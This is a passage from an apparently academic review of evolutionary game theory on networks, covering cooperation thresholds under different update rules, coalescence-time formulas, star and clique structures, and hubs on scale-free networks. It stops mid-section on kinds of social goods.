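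Population size explains part of the gap. The derivation assumes that a player's neighbours are a negligible share of the population, but ten neighbours are a tenth of a population of 100. Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, review exact proofs that the rule holds for large regular networks. For 100 players with ten neighbours each, these exact results give a threshold of 12.25 instead of 10.

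Pair approximation becomes less accurate as selection gets stronger. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators on their grid need a benefit of about 48 times the cost, but pair approximation predicts a ratio of about 4.4. It also gives the same answer for any two networks with the same number of neighbours, although Hauert and Szabó's simulations showed large differences between grids and random networks.

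Starting to spread is also different from taking over the population. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rule with Minus van Baalen and David Rand's condition, b/c > k²/(k − 1), for a few cooperators to begin spreading in a related model. With four neighbours, that condition requires a ratio of 5.3 instead of 4. The fixation probability covers the whole process, from the first cooperator's survival to the disappearance of the last defector.

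### Why the update rule matters

Ohtsuki and colleagues found that, however large the benefit, selection never favours cooperators under the birth-death rule, where an offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent.

The reason lies at the border of a cluster, where a cooperator and a neighbouring defector compete to reproduce. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among her other neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also has the cooperator herself as a neighbour, so both receive the same amount of help, and only the cooperator bears the cost of giving it. In the example with four neighbours, 10 per cent cooperators, b = 5 and c = 1, each has 1.2 cooperating neighbours on average. The cooperator's payoff is therefore 6 − 4 = 2, and the defector's is 6.

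Under the death-birth rule, the two competitors are on either side of an empty site, so a cooperator's help does not go to her rival. Under a third rule, which Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation, a random player either keeps her strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness. Her own payoff now counts too. Defectors at the border earn more than cooperators there, so they are less likely to switch, and the benefit-to-cost threshold rises to k + 2.

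Allen and Nowak explain all these results by comparing payoffs at different distances. In a large network under weak selection, a cooperator earns less on average than her immediate neighbours, by an amount proportional to c. Her average advantage over her neighbours' neighbours is the same multiple of b/k − c. The update rule determines which comparison matters. Imitation uses a weighted average of the two, with weight 2/(k + 2) on the immediate neighbours and k/(k + 2) on the neighbours' neighbours. This average is proportional to b/(k + 2) − c, which is positive when b/c exceeds k + 2.

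| Update rule | Where payoff matters | Whom a cooperator must outdo | Ratio b/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | Which neighbour fills the empty site | Players two steps away | k |
| Birth-death, random parent | Which neighbour the offspring replaces | Players two steps away | k |
| Imitation | Whether to keep one's strategy or copy a neighbour | Both groups | k + 2 |
| Birth-death | Who reproduces | Immediate neighbours | Never enough |
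| Death-birth, random parent | Who dies | Immediate neighbours | Never enough |
| Pairwise comparison | Whether to copy one random neighbour | Immediate neighbours | Never enough |

Cooperation can succeed when payoff matters in the second step, where the neighbours of a single site compete with one another. The second and fifth rows show that the order of birth and death does not determine the outcome by itself.

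A common explanation for the failures is that players help and compete at the same distance, so the effects cancel. Allen and Nowak consider this incomplete, because the birth-death rule doesn't favour cooperation even when players help one set of neighbours and compete with another. They argue that cooperation fails because the players next to a cooperator receive more help than she does.

This sensitivity limits how far b/c > k applies to people. The rule fits someone who ignores her own results and chooses among her neighbours according to their success. The last row describes someone who compares her own success with that of a single neighbour, and there weak selection never favours cooperation. Hauert and Szabó found cooperators persisting under pairwise comparison, but with strong selection and very large benefits.

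### Helping some people and imitating others

The number of neighbours in the rule need not be a simple count. People deal with some of their contacts much more than with others, so Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested that the effective number may be small in many social networks. Allen and Nowak make this precise for networks that look the same from every player's position. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the shares of her interactions that a player has with each neighbour, the effective number is

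1/(e₁² + e₂² + …).

A person who spends half her time with one friend and divides the rest equally among ten others has 11 contacts but an effective number of 3.6.

The people a player helps may also differ from those she imitates. For large networks of the same symmetric kind under the death-birth rule, Allen and Nowak give the condition bp > c, where p is the probability of returning to the starting point after one random step on the network of imitation and one on the network of help. If everyone helps and imitates the same four people, p is 1/4 and the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 4. If everyone still helps four and imitates four, but only two people belong to both groups, p is 1/8 and the ratio must exceed 8. If the groups don't overlap, selection never favours cooperation.

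Random changes of strategy (mutations) also hinder cooperation among neighbours. Allen and Nowak report that the required benefit-to-cost ratio rises with the mutation rate on every kind of network they and their co-authors examined, because mutation scatters defectors among cooperators.

### Coordination on a network

The same derivation covers other games with two strategies. Under weak selection and the death-birth rule, Ohtsuki and colleagues' result implies that the first strategy is more likely to take over a large population than the second when

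(k + 1)R + (k − 1)S > (k − 1)T + (k + 1)P.

With very many neighbours, this becomes risk dominance, R + S > T + P, and their condition for a better-than-neutral chance becomes the one-third rule. With few neighbours, R and P carry more weight because players meet their own type more often than in a well-mixed population.

This can reverse the outcome of a stag hunt. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, hunting hares prevails in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours per player, the two sides of the condition are 20 and 19, so selection favours stag hunting. With five neighbours, the two sides are equal.

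In Ellison's model, neighbours sped up the spread of the risk-dominant strategy. Their effect was different there because his players choose the best reply to what their neighbours are doing, whereas players who copy successful neighbours are influenced by how well a strategy does among others who use it. In a stag hunt, this copying favours the stag hunters.

### Is this kin selection?

The condition for helping between relatives is known as Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who published it in 1964:

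b/c > 1/r,

where the relatedness r is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Hauert and Szabó repeat the story that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane would have given his life for more than two drowning siblings or more than eight drowning cousins. On a network, 1/k takes the place of r. Ohtsuki and colleagues read the likeness as meaningful: the fewer neighbours a player has, the more closely her fate depends on theirs.

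Researchers have disputed whether cooperation on networks amounts to kin selection. Clusters form because offspring settle beside their parents, so neighbours tend to have a common ancestor and share its strategy. Doebeli and Hauert note that one can therefore interpret the effects of spatial structure as kin selection. Allen and Nowak's proofs use identity by descent, a method from population genetics that tracks whether two individuals have inherited the same type from a common ancestor without mutation.

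On the other side, Nowak lists kinship and networks as separate mechanisms, and Hauert and Szabó describe the players in their model as unrelated. Hamilton's rule also gives the wrong threshold if relatedness is measured in a standard way, as the chance that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the chance that a defector's partner does. On a large network under weak selection, this difference is 1/(k − 1). With four neighbours it is 1/3, so Hamilton's rule would put the threshold at 3. The correct threshold is 4 under the death-birth rule and 6 under imitation, and there is none under the birth-death rule, even though relatedness between neighbours is the same in all three cases.

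Defenders of kin selection can answer that this version of Hamilton's rule leaves out the losses that helping causes. The extra offspring of a neighbour who receives help displace other players, some of whom are relatives of the giver. Once these losses are subtracted, the calculation gives the right threshold for each update rule. But the r that makes the simple formula true is then no longer a relatedness that could be measured between two neighbours. To find it, a biologist has to know the network and the update rule, which is the same information that the network calculation uses.

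Complete versions of the two accounts predict the same thresholds, so measuring cooperation cannot show which is right. They differ in what they treat as the cause, most of all when people learn from one another. Two neighbours with the same strategy may have no recent common ancestor and be identical by descent only in the sense that both learned the strategy, directly or through others, from the same earlier player. Network cooperation counts as kin selection if kinship is defined to include such cases, but not if it is restricted to genes.

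## Calculating the threshold for any network

The rule b/c > k assumes a large network in which every player has the same number of neighbours, and few real networks are like that. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found an exact condition that holds under weak selection for any network, including those whose links differ in strength. Applying it only requires solving a system of linear equations.

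### Tracing strategies back in time

The model uses the death-birth rule, and players with a stronger link interact more and copy each other more. A player's payoff is the average over her interactions instead of the total. This choice matters when players have different numbers of neighbours.

Suppose first that payoffs don't affect copying. Each player then got her strategy from a random neighbour, who got it from a random neighbour of her own, and so on. The source of a strategy therefore follows a random walk on the network as we trace it back in time. If the walks traced back from two players, i and j, meet at the same player, both strategies come from her, so i and j must have the same strategy.

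The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of steps until the walks meet, if at each step one of the two, picked at random, moves. It is zero when i and j are the same player. Otherwise it equals one step plus the average coalescence time from the positions after that step:

τ_ij = 1 + ½ Σ_k (p_ik τ_jk + p_jk τ_ik),

where p_ik is the probability that a walk at i moves to k. There is one such equation for each pair of players, and together they determine all the coalescence times.

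Allen and colleagues proved that τ_ij also measures how long i and j have different strategies. If one cooperator starts at a random position among defectors, i and j differ for exactly τ_ij steps, on average, before one strategy takes over. Players with a short coalescence time therefore share a strategy most of the time.

### The formula

Weak selection hardly changes these times, so they can be used to compare average payoffs. A cooperator's competitors under the death-birth rule are the players two steps away. Let t_n be the expected coalescence time for the two ends of a random walk of n steps. (The walk starts at a player chosen in proportion to the total strength of her links.) If T is the expected time until one strategy takes over, players at the two ends of such a walk share a strategy for T − t_n steps. Selection favours cooperators if

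−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

The left side describes a cooperator and the right side her competitor.

- The cooperator pays c for the whole time T.
- She receives b while her neighbour also cooperates, which lasts T − t₁.
- Her competitor pays c while he cooperates, which lasts T − t₂.
- He receives b while his own neighbour cooperates. That neighbour is three steps from the cooperator, so this lasts T − t₃.

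Strictly speaking, these payments depend on when both players cooperate, while the coalescence times measure when they have the same strategy. This halves every difference between the times and leaves the condition unchanged. T cancels, and what remains is b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the threshold is

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The numerator measures how much longer the cooperator pays the cost than her competitor does, and the denominator measures how much longer she receives help. If t₃ equals t₁, both receive help equally often and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the competitor receives more help and the threshold is negative. Selection can then favour spite, in which a player pays a cost to harm a neighbour, if the harm is large enough relative to the cost.

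### When everyone has k neighbours

On a network where every player has k equally strong links, the three times can be calculated by hand. If two walks start from the same player and continue independently, even after they meet, then in the long run every position is equally likely. The walks are therefore in the same place 1/N of the time, and an average of N steps pass between one meeting and the next. The first of these steps takes one walk to a neighbouring player, so walks that start from neighbouring players take t₁ = N − 1 steps on average to meet.

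The other times follow from lengthening the walk by one step. If its two ends are at different players, the extra step uses up one unit of their coalescence time on average. If the ends coincide, the extra step raises the time from 0 to N − 1. Hence

t_{n+1} = t_n − 1 + N × (the probability that an n-step walk ends where it began).

A one-step walk never ends where it began, and a two-step walk does so with probability 1/k. The remaining times are therefore

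t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N − 3 + N/k,

and the threshold is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With 100 players and four neighbours each, the times are 99, 98 and 122 steps, so the threshold is 98/23 = 4.26. As the number of players N grows, the threshold approaches the number of neighbours k. Unlike pair approximation, this derivation allows networks with triangles.

| Neighbours per player (N = 100) | (b/c)* |
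|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 20 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 196 |
| 50 | No ratio is enough |
| 60 | −294 |
| 99 (well-mixed) | −99 |

The threshold is negative once k exceeds N/2, because a cooperator then has so many neighbours that her help also reaches most of her competitors. In the well-mixed population in the last row, selection favours spite if the harm is more than 99 times the cost.

The same times also show how much selection changes the outcome. To a first approximation, a single cooperator takes over with probability

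1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂].

With four neighbours, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 1.09 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a neutral newcomer.

### The star

In a star, one player (the hub) is linked to all the others (the leaves), and each leaf is linked only to the hub. A random walk alternates between the hub and a leaf, so a walk of one or three steps has the hub at one end and a leaf at the other. All hub-leaf pairs have the same coalescence time, so t₃ = t₁ and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favor cooperation.

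With n leaves, the equations need only two unknowns, the time for the hub and a leaf (τ_HL) and the time for two different leaves (τ_LL). From two leaves, either walk must move to the hub, so τ_LL = 1 + τ_HL. From the hub and a leaf, the walks meet at once if the leaf's walk moves. If the hub's walk moves, it reaches a different leaf with probability (n − 1)/n. This gives

τ_HL = 1 + [(n − 1)/2n] τ_LL = (3n − 1)/(n + 1).

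For 100 players, t₁ and t₃ are both 2.96 and t₂ is 1.96.

This can be explained without algebra. When the hub dies, the leaves compete for its site. The hub was their only neighbour, so they all received the same help and differ only in whether they paid the cost. When a leaf dies, only the hub can fill its site, so there is no competition. Help therefore never gives anyone an advantage. But the disadvantage of cooperating is small, because strategies spread so quickly through the hub that payoffs have little time to affect the outcome. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01 again, a cooperator takes over with probability 0.99 per cent.

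### Joining groups that cannot sustain cooperation alone

Adding one link between the hubs of two equal stars lowers the threshold from infinity to 5/2 when the stars are large, or to 2.54 with 100 players in total. The cost of helping still puts cooperators at a disadvantage within each star, but the link lets each hub take over the other's site. A hub whose leaves all cooperate receives nearly b on average, while a hub whose leaves all defect receives almost nothing, so a star of cooperators converts a star of defectors more easily than the reverse.

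In *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues applied the formula to many ways of joining groups, including cliques, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The table covers large groups of equal size and combines their results with those of Allen and colleagues. In the rows on cliques, n is the number of players in each clique.

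| Network | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| One star | No ratio is enough |
| One star whose leaves also have links in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars, a leaf of one linked to the hub of the other | 3 |
| Two stars, leaf linked to leaf | 2.8 |
| Two stars, hub linked to hub | 2.5 |
| Very many stars, every hub linked to every other hub | 1.5 |
| One clique | Negative |
| Two cliques, one direct link | About n² |
| Two cliques, linked through one intermediary | About 0.4n² |
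| Two cliques, linked through two intermediaries in a row | About 4n |

The threshold grows with group size for joined cliques but not for joined stars. For two cliques of 50 people, it is about 2,500 with a direct link and about 200 with two intermediaries. Joining cliques this large makes cooperation possible in principle, but few real acts of help could reach the ratios required. The threshold for joined stars also depends on their relative size. If one star has ten times as many leaves as the other, linking their hubs gives a threshold of about 4.5.

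### Which ties help most

Allen and colleagues found that cooperation does best where pairs of players have strong ties. These ties raise p, the probability that a random walk returns to its starting point on its second step. The condition bp > c for large symmetric networks extends to other large networks where no player is too central, with p replaced by its weighted average over all players.

Strong pairs can even make cooperation succeed where everyone meets everyone. Give each of 100 players one partner with whom she interacts w times as often as with any other person. The threshold is then

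(b/c)* = (w + N − 2)²/[(w − 2)² − N],

which is positive only if w is above √N + 2, or 12 in this case. At w = 20 the threshold is 62. It falls to 4.2 at w = 98, where a player spends half her interactions with her partner, and approaches 1 as w increases further. Partners in this model are also the people whom players copy most. If a person traded mainly with one partner but imitated others, the formula would not apply in this form.

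Small groups have a similar effect. The next table divides 100 players into cliques of equal size with only very weak links between them.

| Division of 100 players | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| 2 groups of 50 | 2,401 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 groups of 5 | 4.26 |
| 50 pairs | 1 |

These values are the same as those for a regular network in which each player has as many neighbours as she has fellow group members, so groups of five give the same result as four neighbours each. In pairs, help can spread whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses.

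Cooperation can still evolve when some players have many contacts, if those players spend little time with each one. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, studied networks on which everyone's links add up to the same total strength, as they would if everyone spent the same amount of time with others. The formula for regular networks still holds if k is replaced by an effective number of neighbours. This number is a harmonic average over the players, so players who spend most of their time with a few contacts influence it most. In one example, 30 players have 5.6 links on average but an effective number of 2.47. In another, half of a large population is arranged in a circle, where each player has two neighbours, the other half is well-mixed, and the links between the halves are weak. The effective number is 4, although the average number of neighbours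 grows without limit as the population grows.

No simple count of links predicts the threshold in general. Allen and colleagues calculated it for 1.3 million computer-generated networks of 100 to 150 players. In 71 per cent, the threshold was positive and always exceeded the average number of neighbours. In the other 29 per cent, no ratio was high enough to favour cooperation. Thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average, and some six-player networks had different thresholds despite identical lists of neighbour counts.

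The threshold for a real population depends on what a researcher counts as a link. The threshold is 7.96 for a network of family, friends and co-workers from the Framingham Heart Study, which has 5,253 people with an average of 6.5 links each. Allen and colleagues also studied herds of zebras and Asiatic wild asses, and found that a network of every observed association is so dense that it behaves like a well-mixed population. When they gave much more weight to the animals' preferred companions, cooperation became possible.

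### One number for every two-strategy game

The threshold concerns the donation game, but it also settles which strategy does better in other games. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that under weak selection the first of two strategies is more common in the long run if

σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. It measures how much more the payoffs between players of the same type count than those between players of different types.

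Under weak selection, only terms proportional to the payoffs matter, so the condition must have the form k₁R + k₂S > k₃T + k₄P for some numbers k₁ to k₄. Swapping the names of the strategies cannot change which one does better, so k₁ = k₄ and k₂ = k₃. Dividing by k₂, which is positive in all but unusual cases, gives σR + S > T + σP, where σ = k₁/k₂. The proof covers update rules in which payoff affects either who reproduces or who dies, while the other event is equally likely for everyone.

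Inserting the payoffs of the donation game gives σ(b − c) − c > b. For σ above 1, this means

(b/c)* = (σ + 1)/(σ − 1), or equivalently σ = [(b/c)* + 1]/[(b/c)* − 1].

Anyone who has calculated the threshold for cooperation therefore also knows σ.

| Population (death-birth rule, rare mutation) | σ | (b/c)* |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, N players | (N − 2)/N | −(N − 1) |
| Star | 1 | No ratio is enough |
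| Large network, k neighbours each | (k + 1)/(k − 1) | k |
| 100 players, 4 neighbours each | 1.61 | 4.26 |
| Two large equal stars, hubs linked | 2.33 | 2.5 |

At σ = 1 the condition is risk dominance. Tarnita and colleagues point out that the value of σ for a well-mixed population reproduces Kandori and colleagues' condition for finite populations. The condition for a coordination game is therefore much the same on a star as in a large well-mixed population, despite their very different structures.

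In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, stag hunting is more common if 4σ > 3 + 2σ, or σ > 1.5. This holds on any network where cooperation in the donation game needs a positive ratio below 5, including two stars with linked hubs. A population can also have a large σ without a fixed network. In a model that Tarnita and colleagues describe, players interact only with those who share a visible trait, which offspring usually inherit. If strategies and traits both change rarely, σ is 1 + √3, so cooperation needs a ratio of about 2.2.

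The condition compares the two strategies only with each other. Outside the donation game, the favoured strategy may still be less likely to take over than a neutral one, as TFT was at intermediate ratios. Frequent mutation also changes σ. For six players with three neighbours each, Tarnita and colleagues' formula gives σ = 1 when mutation is rare, but their simulations suggest 0.937 at a mutation rate of 0.1.

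Under the birth-death rule, Allen, Lippner and Nowak found σ = (N − 2)/N on every network where each player's links add up to the same total strength. On these networks, σ does not depend on the network's shape, and selection never favours cooperation.

### How far the calculation reaches

The formula is exact only as δ approaches zero. Allen and colleagues tested it in simulations with δ = 0.025 and a cost of 1, so that cooperating lowered fitness by 2.5 per cent. Experimenters measured about the same reduction for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The simulated thresholds were close to the calculated ones on several kinds of network with 100 players. Allen and colleagues did not use these simulations to test the formula for people who nearly always copy whoever is doing best.

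In practice, network size limits this calculation. A network of 100 players requires 4,950 equations, and one of 5,000 requires about 12.5 million. Most people have few links, so most of the coefficients are zero, and approximate methods can exploit this. With such a method, Allen and colleagues solved networks with four links per player on a 2011 laptop, taking 12 seconds for 1,000 players and two minutes for 2,000. The Framingham network took three and a half hours on a computing cluster. According to the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, the largest network with a published result still has only about 5,000 players. By comparison, an ordinary laptop can simulate a grid of 160,000 players.

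Strong selection is harder to handle because, without the weak-selection shortcut, a general calculation has to follow every possible arrangement of the two strategies, about a million for 20 players and more than 10³⁰ for 100. In *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016) showed that better mathematics is unlikely to remove this difficulty. In their model, a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to her total payoff, or zero if that total is negative, and her offspring replaces a neighbour.

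Deciding whether a single newcomer has any chance of taking over a network is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that the newcomer can take over only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Calculating the probability of takeover to within a small error is at least as hard as counting all such assignments. If every player always has some chance of reproducing, a newcomer can take over any connected network, so deciding whether it can is trivial, but calculating the probability remains as hard as before.

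If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed, these results rule out a fast method that works for all networks. The fixation probability is still easy to calculate for a well-mixed population at any strength of selection, because only the number of cooperators matters. Wang and colleagues note that exact results also exist for stars.

Recent work extends the weak-selection method to groups and to networks that change. Wang and colleagues divide the method into three steps. They derive a condition from the update rule, insert the payoffs to find which coalescence times the condition needs, and solve for those times on a particular network. Games played in groups change the second step. If each contribution to a common fund adds the same amount, the condition still needs only the coalescence times for pairs. If the value of a contribution depends on who else contributes,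 the condition may require the times at which three or more walks meet. There are many more of these times to solve for, since a population of 100 has 4,950 pairs but 161,700 groups of three.

When a network changes over time, the first step changes too, because a strategy traced into the past follows the links that existed at the time. The modeller must then derive the condition again from the beginning. The same is true when people copy one another across several networks at once, or when some reconsider their behaviour more often than others.

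## Populations in which some players have many more neighbours

The thresholds in the previous section use each player's average payoff, so having more neighbours does not by itself make a player more successful. If payoffs add up instead, well-connected players can earn far more than the rest, and they have more neighbours who might copy them. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation is then much easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. In 2006, they and Tom Lenaerts extended the comparison to the stag hunt and to networks with different levels of inequality.

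### Cooperation on scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert's model produces such a network by adding players one at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing players, and those who already have many links are more likely to gain another. The share of players with k neighbours falls in proportion to 1/k³. In a network of 10,000 players with four neighbours on average, half have only two, while about six have 100 or more.

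Santos and colleagues simulated networks of this size, with R = 1 and P = 0. They varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which covers all three dilemmas. Half the players, at random positions, started as cooperators. In each generation, everyone played once with every neighbour and added up the payoffs. Each player then looked at one random neighbour. If that neighbour had earned more, the player copied her with a probability proportional to the difference. The researchers measured the share of cooperators after 10,000 generations.

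| Population | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Cooperators vanish | Both types coexist | Cooperators vanish if defection is risk-dominant |
| Slightly unequal numbers of neighbours | Cooperators survive in part of the range | Defectors prevail only at high T | Cooperators can survive even if defection is risk-dominant |
| Scale-free, links rearranged at random | Both types coexist over a wider range | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive over a wider range |
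| Scale-free, as Barabási and Albert's model builds it | Cooperators withstand larger losses from exploitation | Defectors vanish | Cooperators eliminate defectors where the two types coexisted before |

The two scale-free networks have the same number of players with each number of neighbours and differ only in who is linked to whom. In Barabási and Albert's model, the oldest players have the most neighbours and tend to be linked to one another, so cooperating hubs can support each other. Randomly rearranging the links removes this advantage.

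Exploitation (a negative S) hindered cooperation more than temptation (a high T) did. A high T raises the income of defectors, but a negative S lowers the income of the cooperating hubs that cooperation depends on. A cooperating hub with 50 cooperating and 50 defecting neighbours earns 50 if S = 0 and nothing if S = −1.

### How a hub spreads cooperation

Suppose that T = 1.5 and S = 0, and that a hub has 100 neighbours, half of them cooperators. Each of these neighbours has only four neighbours.

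1. The hub earns 50 if it cooperates and 75 if it defects. A player with four neighbours can earn at most 6, so the neighbours may copy the hub, but the hub does not copy them.
2. Copying changes the hub's income. If 40 of the defectors around a cooperating hub switch to cooperation, the hub's income rises from 50 to 90. If 40 of the cooperators around a defecting hub switch to defection, its income falls from 75 to 15.
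3. When nearly all its neighbours defect, a defecting hub earns almost nothing. A cooperating neighbour with a few cooperators around her can then earn more, and the hub may copy her.
4. If the hub cooperates long enough to win over some of its neighbours, its income grows again, and this time copying does not reduce it.

A hub can therefore get a high payoff with either strategy, but it keeps that payoff only by cooperating. Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos (2009), in *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation*, also found that a cooperating hub converts defectors with few neighbours first, because it can overtake them more easily than it can overtake another hub. By the time it competes with a defecting hub, that hub may already have lowered its own payoff by turning its neighbours into defectors.

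These simulations use fairly strong selection and start with many cooperators. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph* that position also matters under weak selection, where a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises with the number of her neighbours. Both results assume that players tend to copy those who earn more, and experiments with people have tested this assumption.

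### Too much inequality makes the outcome a matter of luck

Hubs can also lead everyone to defect. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, measured whether cooperators tended to become more or less common at each stage of many simulations. The players always faced a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. But when everyone had the same number of neighbours, the population behaved as if it were playing a snowdrift game, and cooperators and defectors coexisted for a long time. On scale-free networks it behaved as if it were playing a stag hunt, in which cooperators had to cross an invasion barrier.

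This barrier falls over time if cooperators survive long enough to occupy the hubs. Pinheiro and colleagues show two simulations with the same payoffs (T = 1.25 and S = −0.25), each starting with 50 per cent cooperators. One ended with everyone cooperating and the other with everyone defecting.

In *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) gradually varied how unequally links were distributed among players. They built networks of 1,000 players in which each newcomer links to two existing players, chosen with probability proportional to age raised to the power α. At α = 0 age makes no difference, and as α increases the oldest players get more of the links. The payoffs were T = λ and S = 1 − λ, so a larger λ makes the dilemma harsher.

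Cooperation needed a minimum level of inequality, especially when selection was weak. With a selection strength of 0.3, cooperators reliably won in the widest range of dilemmas when α was between 0.6 and 0.9. Above 0.9, cooperators won some simulations in harsher dilemmas but lost some in milder ones. The outcome then depended strongly on whether the hubs happened to start as cooperators, and only weakly on how everyone else started. Cooperating hubs still needed other cooperators around them to succeed.

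"Intermediate" inequality is still considerable. In large networks of this type, the share of players with k neighbours is proportional to k raised to the power −(1 + α)/α. Barabási and Albert's exponent of −3 corresponds to α = 0.5, so the best networks were somewhat more unequal than theirs.

Whether unequal networks help cooperation also depends on features other than the number of neighbours. Many real networks contain tightly knit groups in which a player's neighbours are also linked to one another. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that clusters of cooperators in such groups can sustain cooperation better than hubs do, and that large differences in the number of neighbours can hinder it.

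### When payoffs do not simply add up

Hubs prosper in these models largely because they play more often. In the examples with S = 0, each additional neighbour brings a payoff of at least zero, so having more neighbours is never a disadvantage. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda asked what happens if maintaining a relationship reduces a player's payoff.

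He subtracted an amount h from each player's payoff for every neighbour. This changes who is successful on an unequal network, but it has no effect if everyone has the same number of neighbours, and it does not change which strategy earns more in a single game. Suppose h = 0.6 and half of each player's neighbours are cooperators. A cooperating hub with 100 neighbours earns 50 − 60 = −10, while a cooperator with four neighbours earns 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the hub now has reason to copy its neighbours.

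Masuda compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players, who had eight neighbours on average, with random networks in which every player had exactly eight. The payoffs were R = 1 and S = P = 0 before the cost was subtracted.

| Cost per neighbour (h) | Result on the scale-free network |
|---|---|
| Below 0.24 | Much more cooperation than on the equal network |
| 0.3 | More cooperation only if T is at most 1.4 |
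| 0.6 | More cooperation only if T is at most 1.1 |
| 1 | No advantage |
| 2 or more | Players with few neighbours keep their starting strategies for a very long time |

In the last row, about half the players were still cooperating after 5,000 generations, whatever the temptation. Half was also the starting share, so this may not show an advantage of the scale-free network. Some players kept their first strategy for more than 300,000 generations, and Masuda expected cooperation to decline eventually.

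Averaging payoffs instead of adding them also removes the hubs' advantage. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, simulated both methods on grids and on scale-free networks. With added payoffs, the scale-free network supported more cooperation than the grid. With averaged payoffs, most of this advantage disappeared, and for some games the scale-free network did worse.

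A star with 99 leaves shows why. If payoffs are averaged, a leaf that helps the hub loses c but raises the hub's payoff by only b/99. The hub can raise every leaf's payoff by b while its own average falls by only c. Helping is therefore inefficient for 99 of the 100 players. Maciejewski and colleagues prefer adding payoffs because everyone then plays the same game, though at different rates.

Whether to add up a player's payoffs or average them depends on what people copy. Adding is appropriate if a trader's rivals notice her total income, and averaging if they judge her by the profit on a typical deal. Time also limits how many relationships a player can benefit from. Maciejewski and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which interactions and changes of strategy happened at random times. When players interacted many times between changes of strategy, the grid and the scale-free network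 supported nearly the same amount of cooperation. This happened because chance gave some players on the grid more interactions than others, and copying amplified the difference.

Adding up payoffs also affects how often new strategies appear, if they arise from mistakes in copying. In a large star of cooperators, the hub earns so much that a leaf comparing itself with the hub almost always copies it. In a star of defectors, everyone earns zero, so a leaf copies the hub only half the time. Mistakes are therefore about twice as frequent among cooperators, which gives defectors about twice as many attempts to take over. Comparing the two strategies' chances of taking over is then not enough to determine which is more common in the long run.

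### Contributing the same amount however many people benefit

In the models so far, a cooperator with 100 neighbours pays the cost 100 times. In 2008, Santos and Pacheco examined a different assumption using a public goods game, in which group members can contribute to a common fund. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual version on a network, which has one group centred on each player. A player with k neighbours therefore belongs to k + 1 groups, her own and those of her neighbours. In each group, the total contribution is multiplied by some factor and shared equally among all members, including those who gave nothing.

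A cooperator can contribute a fixed amount to each of her groups or divide one fixed amount among them. If the amount is 1, a player with 100 neighbours contributes 101 in total under the first scheme, and a player with two neighbours contributes 3. Under the second scheme, each contributes 1. On scale-free networks, cooperation did better under the second scheme.

Pacheco and colleagues found the same in a two-player game, which is easier to calculate. Each contribution is multiplied by F, and the two players share the result equally. At F = 1.8, a cooperator who contributes 1 gets 0.9 back and her partner gets 0.9, so she loses 0.1 by contributing.

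Consider a cooperating hub with 100 neighbours who have four neighbours each. It competes with a defecting neighbour who has only cooperators around her.

- If cooperators contribute 1 to each game, the defector earns 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. The hub loses 100 × 0.1 = 10 on its own contributions and gains 0.9 from each cooperating neighbour. It needs 16 of them to earn more than the defector.
- If cooperators divide a contribution of 1 among all their games, the defector earns 0.68. The hub loses only 0.1 and gains 0.225 from each cooperating neighbour. Four of them are enough.

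With 200 neighbours, the hub needs 27 cooperators under the first scheme but still only four under the second. In simulations with F = 1.8 under the first scheme, cooperation on scale-free networks collapsed when players averaged more than about ten neighbours. Under the second, it survived when they averaged about four times as many.

### Three kinds of social good

McAvoy, Allen and Nowak extended this distinction in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* by asking separately whether the cost and the total benefit grow with the number of recipients. They call a player who provides the good a producer. In their two-letter labels, p stands for "proportional" and f for "fixed"; the first letter describes the benefit and the second the cost.

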